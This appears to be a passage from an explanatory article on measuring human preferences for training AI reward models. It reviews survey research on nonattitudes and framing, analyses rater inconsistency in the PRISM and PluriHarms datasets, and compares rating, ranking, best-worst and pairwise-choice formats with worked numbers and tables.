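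The same pattern can also arise when nobody is guessing. If everyone has a fixed opinion but misreports it 18.4% of the time, 30% still change sides and the correlation among the rest is still 0.57. Each possible sequence of three answers is as common in this population as in the one with guessers. A fourth interview would distinguish them, because 22.5% of the population with guessers would give two answers on each side, compared with 13.5% of the population without. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* used the same interviews to reject the claim that only 20% to 30% of Americans had true attitudes, partly because people with a real attitude can give different answers at different times.

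People who have opinions may also answer without consulting them. In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick applied the term satisficing, which means settling for something good enough, to survey answers. A careful respondent interprets the question, recalls relevant beliefs, combines them into a judgment and fits it to the options. Someone who satisfices does these steps carelessly, or skips the recall and judgment and picks the first acceptable option. Satisficing becomes more likely as questions get harder and motivation falls. Unlike random error, it can bias answers in a consistent direction. If tired raters tend to pick the response on the left, hiring more of them won't remove the bias.

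Offering a "no opinion" option may reduce the number of judgments people make without a settled preference. In 1980, George Bishop and colleagues reported that about a third of people surveyed in the Cincinnati area gave an opinion on the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. Far fewer did so when interviewers first asked whether they had an opinion.

Krosnick argued against the "no opinion" option because it also gives people with real opinions an easy way to avoid thinking. In experiments he and colleagues published in 2002, less educated respondents were the most likely to choose it, and more people chose it late in the survey or when they could answer in secret. If the option had mainly removed guesses, the remaining answers should have been more stable over time, but they were not. Bishop's and Krosnick's findings are compatible, because nobody can know anything about an imaginary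 law, but a rater who answers "cannot say" about a long program might have reached a view by reading it.

### Preferences that depend on the question

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations are prominent at that moment. In a standard example, people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the bet they rejected. Another example is the framing effect, in which two descriptions of the same facts lead to different choices.

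In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group chose between the same programmes, described by how many people would die instead of how many would be saved. Only 22% of them chose the certain option, under which 400 people would die.

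Guessing cannot explain these results, because it would pull both shares towards 50%. Each wording produced a clear majority, and a reward model trained on either set of judgments would fit them well. More raters would only make the estimate of each wording's effect more precise.

Raters who share the same values can still disagree because they interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Consistency tests would not detect this difference, so developers have to ask raters how they understood the question. They should resolve such disagreements by clarifying the instructions rather than by deciding whose values should count.

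### An identical greeting scored 10, 50 and 100

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check whether raters' answers express preferences before deciding how to combine them. It looks for inconsistent raters in two public datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked with language models and scored the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI assistant were, from 0 to 100.

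Ghafouri and colleagues paired ratings that the same person had given to similar prompts, with a minimum similarity of 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (20%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (36%). They then sorted the 44 PRISM pairs with identical prompts, responses and models by the likely cause of the difference.

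| Classification | Pairs | Example | Scores from one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hello", answered with a greeting and an offer of help | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's message | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

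These 44 pairs cannot show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. Three of the pairs can also come from one person's three scores for the greeting. The categories depend partly on the researchers' view of whether anyone could have a preference about the content. They reasoned from the start that greetings give no basis for a preference, and they classified all 18 pairs with generic content as non-attitudes. They present the link between content and category as support for their scheme, but it largely follows from that initial reasoning.

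Several of the examples include a score of 50, and some of these scores may be missing answers. Kirk and colleagues report a spike in PRISM's scores at 50, where participants had not moved the slider. After the first turn, PRISM also shows two responses from the same model, which could easily produce the same short greeting twice. A rater who scored one copy and ignored the other would look inconsistent.

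The wider percentages may also include some justified differences. In 71 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the two prompts or responses were not identical. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers expected one prompt to be rated as more harmful. About 106 of the large differences were in the expected direction. On the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 82 of 281 ratings (29%) differed by more than 15 points.

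Two of those three pairs show different kinds of inconsistency. One contains two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One rater scored them 100 and 0, and the average rating was 15 points higher for the version that mentioned ignoring alarms. This shared shift suggests that the wording mattered, or that raters saw a real difference. The other pair contains two questions about how to look for weaknesses in an app. For this pair, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost equal, at 48 and 49. That looks more like random error than a common response to the wording.

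### The 18.6% and what it measures

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. In their simulation, panels of five raters voted on each of the 150 PluriHarms prompts. Using only the more consistent half of raters changed 17 verdicts, or 11%, and using only the less consistent half changed 11 verdicts. The 18.6% figure appears to add the two together. Li and colleagues had chosen mostly borderline prompts for PluriHarms, and on such prompts a small change in the panel can easily reverse the result.

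Nobody rated a PluriHarms prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, relative to random sets of that person's ratings. Someone who rates four firearms requests 20, 40, 60 and 80, in order of danger, can look less consistent than someone who rates all four 90. The less consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards leniency among people with unstable judgments, but these raters may have drawn finer distinctions.

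Evidence also suggests that many differences between raters are real. When Li and colleagues adapted safety models to individual raters, the models predicted those people's ratings better, which would not happen if people differed only by chance. Personal traits alone explained just 2.3% of the variation, though most of the variation was between prompts rather than people.

Both datasets use scores out of 100, while most reward data are comparisons, and a rater whose scores are unstable can still choose reliably between two responses unless they are nearly equal. Suppose each score varies at random with a standard deviation of 15 points. Two scores for the same text would then differ by at least 15 points 48% of the time, more often than in either dataset. The rater would still pick the better of two responses 98% of the time if their true scores were 42 points apart, the average gap when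 Broukhim and colleagues' readers named a winner. If the true scores were 4 points apart, about the average gap in those readers' ties, the rater would be right only 57% of the time.

### Whether a better noise model would be enough

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent judgments should not all be treated as noise, because their causes need different remedies. They say developers should discard a non-attitude, redesign the question behind a constructed preference, repair a faulty interface and keep a genuine disagreement. They accept that statisticians can already model noise that varies between raters and items, and that if someone picks A in 75% of contexts, training on a weak preference for A can be reasonable. But they add that ordinary noise models assume errors have no direction, whereas the inconsistent raters in PluriHarms were more lenient.

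The point about leniency is weak, because a model can give each rater a personal offset. The point about remedies is stronger. A rich enough model could include a share of guesses and an effect for each wording, but developers lack the data to fit one, because no model can separate guessing from a weak preference if each rater judges each pair once.

Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. For 10,000 judgments at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Varying the wording of the repeated items would also reveal framing effects. Ghafouri and colleagues do not establish whether using these results to filter or reweight raters improves the reward model.

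### Teaching people to fit the formula

Developers can also influence raters to judge as the preference model assumes, rather than changing the model to fit the raters. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a simple driving game. Each move subtracts one point, a coin adds one, reaching the destination adds 50 and hitting a sheep subtracts 50. Participants learned these rewards and then compared short stretches of driving.

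The researchers considered two main rules for such comparisons. Under the partial return rule, people prefer the path that earns more points. Under the regret rule, they prefer the path that departs less from the best possible play. Both use the logistic curve:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(\text{return}_1 - \text{return}_2) \quad \text{or} \quad \sigma(\text{regret}_2 - \text{regret}_1)$$

Suppose a car makes three moves. On one path it collects two coins and ends three squares further from the destination, for a return of −1. On the other it ends three squares nearer, for a return of −3. The coin path is better by 2 points on partial return. But it leaves the car six squares further from the destination than the direct path does, which will lose it 6 points later, so the direct path is better by 4 points on regret.

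Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of moving people towards one rule or the other. Showing each path's return or regret on the screen made choices fit the corresponding rule significantly better. Teaching people to calculate return or regret also did so, with ten people in each condition. When people were trained in one game and then judged another, only the partial return training still had a significant effect on their choices, perhaps because regret is tiring to work out.

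The lightest intervention changed only the question people were asked. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to encourage a third rule instead moved people significantly towards regret.

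The question experiments had only nine or ten people per condition. In the first, the researchers removed 33 of 60 participants for failing tests of understanding or attention. They also excluded every "can't tell" answer, so these results describe people who understood the game and were willing to choose.

The rules have little room to differ on a single response to a prompt, as the researchers acknowledge, but they could diverge in longer conversations. A tutor who gives a student the answer produces a better immediate outcome, but giving a hint may be the better decision. Raters asked "which do you prefer?" have to decide whether to judge the outcome or the decision.

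### Better measurement or a shaped answer

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their method changes how people express preferences without changing the preferences themselves. That description is reasonable for the game, because the participants had learned a fixed set of rewards. The researchers could also check the result by training a driver on the choices and seeing how well it played.

The interventions helped in most conditions. The exception was training people to use partial return and then testing them in the same game. Their choices fitted the rule much better than the control group's, but the reward learned from those choices produced worse driving. The researchers attribute this to a weakness of the partial return rule, which can leave part of the reward undetermined. A closer fit to the model therefore did not mean a more accurate reward. As an extreme example, if a developer told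 raters always to choose the longer response, a reward model would predict their choices almost perfectly without learning anything about quality.

Most text has no known reward to check against. A new question may also change what raters consider, as well as how they report it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people changed their behaviour because they knew it would train an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach the system a norm.

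Whether such influence is legitimate depends on the rater's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgment, raters who supply independent evidence, and raters who have the authority to decide. Designers who want their own standard applied can train raters in it openly. On factual questions, such as whether a substance is toxic at a given dose, training helps if it makes raters more accurate. But if raters are supposed to decide how a chatbot should discuss abortion, and a change of wording reverses their verdict, whoever chose the wording has made part of the decision.

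## Which ways of asking recover what raters value

Since every way of asking affects the answer, developers have to judge elicitation formats by what they can do with the answers. Five tests are useful:

- Repeatability: a rater who sees the same item again gives the same answer.
- Agreement: different raters give the same answer.
- Prediction: the answers predict later choices, or choices that cost the rater something.
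- Comparability: an answer means the same thing on different prompts and from different raters.
- Cost: the time or money each judgment takes, including the time to read.

How much each test matters depends on the purpose. Comparability across prompts is irrelevant to best-of-n selection but matters a great deal in reinforcement learning.

### Agreement can mislead

Developers can easily raise agreement between raters without learning more about what they value. For example, NVIDIA raised it in HelpSteer2 by filtering out disagreement. Coarse formats also produce more agreement by chance, since two people who guess will agree 50% of the time on a binary choice but only 14% of the time on a seven-point scale.

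Averaging can also hide disagreement. If the scores of any two raters have a correlation of $r$, then the average scores of two separate groups of $n$ raters have a correlation of

$$R = \frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

With $r = 0.3$ and $n = 20$, $R$ is 0.90, so the averages are very stable even though they poorly reflect any one rater's view. A bias that all raters share, such as a preference for longer responses, makes the averages even more stable.

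Predicting a different kind of choice is a harder test. The prices in Whitfill and Slocum's dataset passed such a test by predicting which whole model a labeler preferred, but few studies that compare formats include one.

### Ratings and rankings in surveys

In 1985, Duane Alwin and Jon Krosnick compared ratings with rankings using an experiment in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. Some people rated the importance of 13 qualities in a child, such as obedience and good judgment. Others picked out the most and least important ones, which gives a partial ranking. Both methods put the qualities in much the same order for the population as a whole, but they differed in how they described individuals. In the rankings, people who valued independent judgment tended to place obedience low, while the ratings showed no such clear opposition.

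Part of that opposition arises because ranks have a fixed total, so moving one quality up must move others down. Even if people ranked 13 qualities at random, the ranks of any two would have a correlation of −1/12, and with four items it would be −1/3.

Ratings have the opposite weakness, because people can call everything very important. In a 1988 follow-up, Krosnick and Alwin linked the weaker results for ratings to people who gave most qualities the same score. But some people value several things equally, and a ranking forces them to invent a difference. That may be why Gregory Maio and colleagues found in 1996 that ratings were the more valid measure of values.

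A rater who scores four responses 7, 7, 7 and 6 may think that three are equally good, or may be saving effort. Developers could find out which by including an obviously bad response. A ranking of the same four responses would not show how close they are in quality. It also would not show how good they are overall, since the best of four dangerous answers still ranks first.

### How many points a scale needs

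In 2000, Carolyn Preston and Andrew Colman had 149 people rate a shop or restaurant on scales with 2 to 11 points and on a 101-point scale. Scales with two, three or four points did relatively poorly on reliability and validity. Results improved up to about seven points, and repeatability tended to fall beyond ten. The 100-point sliders in PRISM and PluriHarms may therefore record finer differences than raters can reproduce.

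Longer scales can also put people off answering. Hu, Ahn and Jasin (2026), in *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes*, weigh this loss of answers against the extra information in each one, for a company that uses customers' ratings to choose which products to send. They measure how much each answer reveals about products near the cutoff for selection. Using film ratings to set the model's parameters, they estimate that a five-point answer carries about 1.7 times as much information as a like or dislike, so the longer scale is better as long as it cuts the number of completed questionnaires by less than about 40%. Netflix found that a thumbs up or down drew about three times as many ratings as five stars. With a loss that large, the five-point scale would collect only 57% as much information as likes and dislikes.

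The ratio of 1.7 also depends on where people start to press "like". In this model, if a product is exactly at that threshold, a like or dislike carries 64% of the information in the customer's exact opinion, so no finer scale could carry more than 1.57 times as much. The ratio can reach 1.7 only because the cutoff is far enough from the threshold that most people press the same button. A thumbs up or down on language model responses likewise carries less information once nearly all of the responses are good.

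### Raters who use the scale differently

Survey researchers use the term response styles for habits of answering that have little to do with the question. Some people agree with most statements, while others favour the ends or the middle of a scale. In 1995, Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson reported that students in the United States chose extreme answers more often than students in Japan and Taiwan, who chose the midpoint more often.

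When developers average raw scores, raters who favour the extremes have the most influence. Suppose one rater gives response A a 1 and response B a 7, and two others give A a 5 and B a 4. B wins by an average of 5.0 to 3.7, although two of the three raters prefer A. This is the right result if the first rater cares much more than the others, but not if that rater just tends to use the ends of the scale.

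Developers can rescale each rater's scores to the same average and spread but, as with prices, this can erase real differences in how much people care. Rescaling also needs many scores from each rater. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) quotes John Langford, programme chair of a large machine learning conference in 2012, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and generally found it harmful.

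Anchoring vignettes correct for response styles by asking people to rate fictional characters as well as themselves. Gary King and colleagues introduced them in 2004, with a survey that asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address their concerns. Chinese respondents reported having more say than Mexican ones. Respondents also rated characters whose influence ranged from considerable to none, and more than 40% of the Chinese respondents placed themselves below the character with the least influence. When the researchers measured each person's answer against that person's ratings of the characters, the order of the two countries reversed.

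Developers could use reference responses in the same way. Suppose two raters give a new response a 5. One rater has scored a weak, a middling and a strong reference 2, 4 and 6, so the new response falls between middling and strong. The other has scored them 4, 6 and 7, so for this rater the new response falls between weak and middling. With three references, a new response can take one of seven positions: below all of them, level with one of them, between two adjacent ones, or above all of them.

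The method assumes that raters apply the scale to the references as they do to everything else, and that they agree on how good each reference is. The second assumption could easily fail for chatbot responses. If one rater dislikes the strong reference because it is blunt, the correction treats a real difference in taste as a difference in scale use. For graded comparisons, reference pairs may work better. If every rater graded the same two pairs, one where the better response fixes a spelling error and one where it fixes a dangerous dose, developers could see what each rater means by "much better".

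### The best and worst of four

In best-worst scaling, raters see several items, usually four, and pick the best and the worst instead of using a numerical scale. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) explains that if A is best and D is worst, then A beats B, C and D, while B and C both beat D. Two picks therefore settle five of the six pairs, all but B against C. An item's score is the number of times it was picked as best minus the number of times it was picked as worst, divided by the number of times it appeared. An item that appears eight times, with five picks as best and one as worst, scores 0.5.

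Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, tested the method by having crowdworkers judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases are. Some crowdworkers gave each term a total of 20 ratings on a nine-point scale. Others judged the terms in sets of four, with the same total number of annotations. The researchers then repeatedly split each method's annotations into two random halves and correlated the two resulting rankings.

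| Terms | Number of terms | Best-worst | Rating scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,207 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Single words | 1,621 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Phrases | 1,586 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong" | 83 | 0.79 | 0.17 |

The last row exaggerates how weak ratings are in general, because correlations fall when all the items have similar values. But best-worst scaling still reached a correlation of 0.79 over the same narrow range. Ratings were also inconsistent. When workers rated 180 terms a second time, they changed their score in 37% of cases, and they did so more often the longer the interval.

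Kiritchenko and Mohammad matched the reliability of their full set of ratings with only 30% as many best-worst annotations. But each of those annotations required reading four terms instead of one, so raters using best-worst scaling read twelve terms for every ten read by raters using the scale. Reading a word takes almost no time, so best-worst scaling was still more efficient in this experiment. For responses of several hundred words, reading would take up most of the rater's time, and much of that advantage could disappear.

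The test also measured only reproducibility, because nobody knows the true values. Kiritchenko and Mohammad argue that we can be confident the scores are right if separate groups produce similar ones, but a bias shared by both groups would also produce similar scores.

In 2018, Geoff Hollis and Chris Westbury compared formats for judging properties of words, such as pleasantness and concreteness. Best-worst scaling usually gave the scores that best predicted other data, and it needed fewer judgments. They also found signs that the formats measured somewhat different things. *You are an expert annotator* (2024) tried several formats with GPT-3 as the annotator and found best-worst scaling the most reliable, although this is evidence about a language model, not people.

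Like Bradley-Terry scores, best-worst scores cannot show how much better a consistent winner is. If a prompt has only four responses, a single judgment gives the best response a score of 1, the worst −1 and the other two 0, however much they differ.

### Scores against choices

In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) tested whether scores carry more information than choices between two items. Scores might be expected to, because a score from 0 to 100 can take 101 values and a choice only two, and because the choices can be worked out from the scores. In seven tasks on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, the researchers randomly assigned workers either to choose between two items or to give each item a number. They then turned the numbers into choices by comparing consecutive answers.

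| Task | Error in choices | Error in converted scores | Median time for choices | Median time for scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Count of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
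| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

The last two tasks have no correct answers, so "error" there means the share of answers that disagreed with one another. Choices had lower error in six of the seven tasks, though sometimes only slightly. People evidently do not compare two items by scoring each one in their heads and subtracting. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reached the same conclusion from a formal test on these data.

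Choices took less time than scores per item, but not consistently less per answer. Judging by the numbers of answers listed in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, workers made one choice for every two items they would have scored. A single choice therefore took 0.9 to 1.5 times as long as a single score in the six tasks the paper covers.

Shah and colleagues also worked out which format gives better estimates once many answers are combined. Suppose each score has random error with variance $\sigma_c^2$, and $n$ scores are spread evenly over $d$ items. The average squared error per item is then

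$$\sigma_c^2\,\frac{d}{n}$$

For choices that follow Thurstone's model with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the error is also proportional to $\sigma^2 d/n$, with a multiplier that depends on how widely the items vary relative to the noise. Which format has the smaller error therefore depends on how noisy each kind of judgment is, and on these constants, rather than on the amount of data.

A choice between two nearly equal responses carries 64% of the information in a direct reading of their difference. For ten such responses, this makes choices a better format than scores if $\sigma^2$ is less than about $1.4\sigma_c^2$. Subtracting two independent scores would give a variance of $2\sigma_c^2$, so the variance of a direct comparison has to be about 30% lower than that. If a choice also takes twice as much effort, because the rater has to read two responses, the limit falls to $0.7\sigma_c^2$.

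Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, an earlier version of the same work, recommend measuring the noise before picking a format. Developers would collect a few responses in each format to questions with known answers. This is practical for factual accuracy, but how engaging a story is has no known correct answer.

Both versions also report how well the pooled answers of five workers recovered the truth in three tasks. Choices gave the better ranking in all three, but scores gave a slightly smaller squared error for spelling mistakes. The result for distances looks unreliable because it implies that pooled scores put 46% of pairs in the wrong order, although individual workers' scores had an error of only 20%. The 2014 version gave the individual error as 46%, so the researchers probably corrected that figure without updating the pooled result.

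According to the theory, for a given number of choices, comparing neighbours in a long chain also gives much larger errors than spreading the choices over all pairs. Comparing every response with one common reference gives errors within a constant factor of those from using all pairs. This kind of indirect comparison could distinguish a spelling error from dangerous advice.

### What rater thresholds hide and reveal

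Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings can be inefficient even when raters make no mistakes. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) assumes that all raters agree on the order of the items but that each has a personal threshold for giving a thumbs up. A rater can separate two items only if this threshold falls between them. Because nobody knows the thresholds in advance, many raters add no new information.

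They prove that a nearly perfect ranking of $n$ items needs a number of raters proportional to $n^2$, whereas sorting by error-free comparisons takes on the order of $n \log n$ choices. For 100 items, 10,000 raters would leave an average total error of at most about two places across all the items, while sorting would take fewer than 600 comparisons. Real comparisons contain errors, so the practical difference is smaller, but the argument explains why it is hard to separate two very good responses with ratings. Differences between lenient and strict raters can also be useful, because if everyone had the same threshold, the ratings could only divide the items into two groups.

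Wang and Shah argue against the common belief that only the order of scores is useful when raters have unknown scales. Suppose two reviewers each score one of two papers, assigned at random. The lenient reviewer would give the better paper 0.9 and the worse one 0.8, while the strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. If the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, it scores higher, 0.9 to 0.1. If the papers are swapped, the worse paper scores higher, 0.8 to 0.3.

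The gap is larger when the higher score is right, 0.8 against 0.5. This holds for any two reviewers who would each score the better paper higher. Wang and Shah therefore pick the higher-scored paper at random, with a probability that increases with the gap $g$, such as

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{g}{1+g}\right)$$

In the example, this method is right 52.8% of the time. With one paper per reviewer, rankings contain no information, so a method that used only rankings would be right 50% of the time. The first method beats guessing for every pair of scales, but the advantage can be tiny. Wang and Shah restrict their argument to careful work such as peer review, because in quick crowdsourced tasks people's scores may not match their own rankings.

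### Mixing formats

Ratings are quick and pairwise choices separate items close in value, so using both may be better than using either alone. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) fit one set of item scores to both kinds of answer by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item at the threshold. They tested this on 100 items with simulated raters. When ratings and choices took the same effort and the pairs were random, mixing them did not help.

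Mixing ratings and choices helped under different conditions, where choices cost three or eight times as much as ratings, errors on the best items counted most, and ratings came first so that raters could then choose mainly among promising items. In the most favourable case, a correlation weighted towards the best items rose from about 0.6 with either format alone to more than 0.9 with both. Any split that gave each format at least 10% of the budget worked about equally well. But that budget was enough for 1,000 ratings per item, far more than any developer is likely to collect.

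In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) used a more realistic budget, equal to the effort of four ratings per item. After each answer, their algorithm decides which items to ask about next and whether to ask for a thumbs-up-or-down rating or a choice between items. It mostly collects ratings at first, then compares the leading candidates. The researchers measured how much quality was lost by failing to select the best items. Collecting only ratings lost 1.3 to 16 times as much as using the algorithm.

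When a choice cost twice as much as a rating, choices alone did about as well as a mixture of choices and ratings. When a choice cost three times as much, the loss grew by 57% to 167% with choices alone and by 43% to 88% with the mixture. Spending the first half of the budget on ratings and the rest on choices came close to the full algorithm in some settings but was up to 29% worse in others. All the raters were simulated and shared the same underlying values, so the study does not show how mixing works when people disagree.

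In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained a separate reward model on each of six kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, scores for a general type of behaviour, and comparisons between two types of behaviour. The tasks were simulated robot control and driving. Feedback about types of behaviour generally gave the best results. The average of the six reward models matched the best single format for one robot but did no better than a typical format for another.

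A computer generated all of this feedback, much of it directly from the true reward. The scores for types of behaviour were averages of the true reward, and no human rater could give scores that precise. The study is more informative about how to judge a format. Reward models that correlated more closely with the true reward did not reliably train better agents, so developers need to test the trained agent as well as the reward model.

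There is less evidence from real raters, although the HelpSteer2 reward model with the best benchmark score learned from both ratings and graded comparisons.

### Ninety minutes for twenty responses

Suppose a developer wants to find the best of 20 responses to one prompt and can pay for 90 minutes of rater time. Rating a response thumbs up or down takes one minute, and choosing between two responses takes three. As in Goldberger and Rudi's simulations, quality follows a normal curve, raters correctly judge whether a random response is above or below average 75% of the time, and they correctly choose the better of two random responses 85% of the time.

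Four ratings per response take 80 minutes. In this model, a random response gets a thumbs up from all $k$ of its raters with probability $1/(k+1)$. On average, 4 of the 20 responses therefore get four thumbs up, and the ratings give no way to tell which of them is best.

If the developer spends the whole 90-minute budget on choices, raters can make 30. Only 10 of the 190 possible pairs compare two of the five best responses, so if the pairs are random, one or two of the 30 choices will be between those responses. A knockout tournament would need only 19 choices, but one mistake could eliminate the best response.

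The developer could instead collect three ratings per response in the first hour. On average, five responses would then have three thumbs up, and the best of the 20 would be among them 87% of the time. The last 30 minutes would leave time for ten choices, enough to compare every pair of the five.

This plan finds a good response but gives little idea of how much better it is than the runner-up. A developer who also has to decide whether an improvement on this prompt is worth a loss on another should spend some of the time collecting graded comparisons or prices.

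### What each format preserves

| Format | What it preserves | What distorts it | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary choice | Order, and how reliably raters choose | Screen position, forced guesses, differences that are easy to spot but unimportant | Choosing among responses to one prompt |
| Choice with ties | Order, and some evidence of near-equality | One button for several kinds of tie, and reluctance or eagerness to use it | Close pairs, preferably with a separate "cannot say" |
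| Graded comparison | Order and rough strength | Different meanings of "much better", and unequal steps between grades | General reward models, with reference pairs to check how raters use the grades |
| Rating | Order and overall level | Response styles, recently seen items, and too many top scores | Screening many responses, or finding prompts with no good response |
| Ranking | The full order of a set | Forced distinctions, hidden cycles, and effects of the other options | A few short responses to one prompt |
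| Best-worst | The two extremes of a set, and most of its order | Effects of the other options, and the time to read four items | Words, phrases and other short items |
| Price | Strength, in a unit that one rater can use on every prompt | Anchors, wealth, and insensitivity to the size of a benefit | Trade-offs between prompts for one developer or rater |
| Response time | Extra evidence of strength when choices are nearly unanimous | Reading time, interruptions, and how quickly a difference catches the eye | Short items in controlled tasks, alongside choices |
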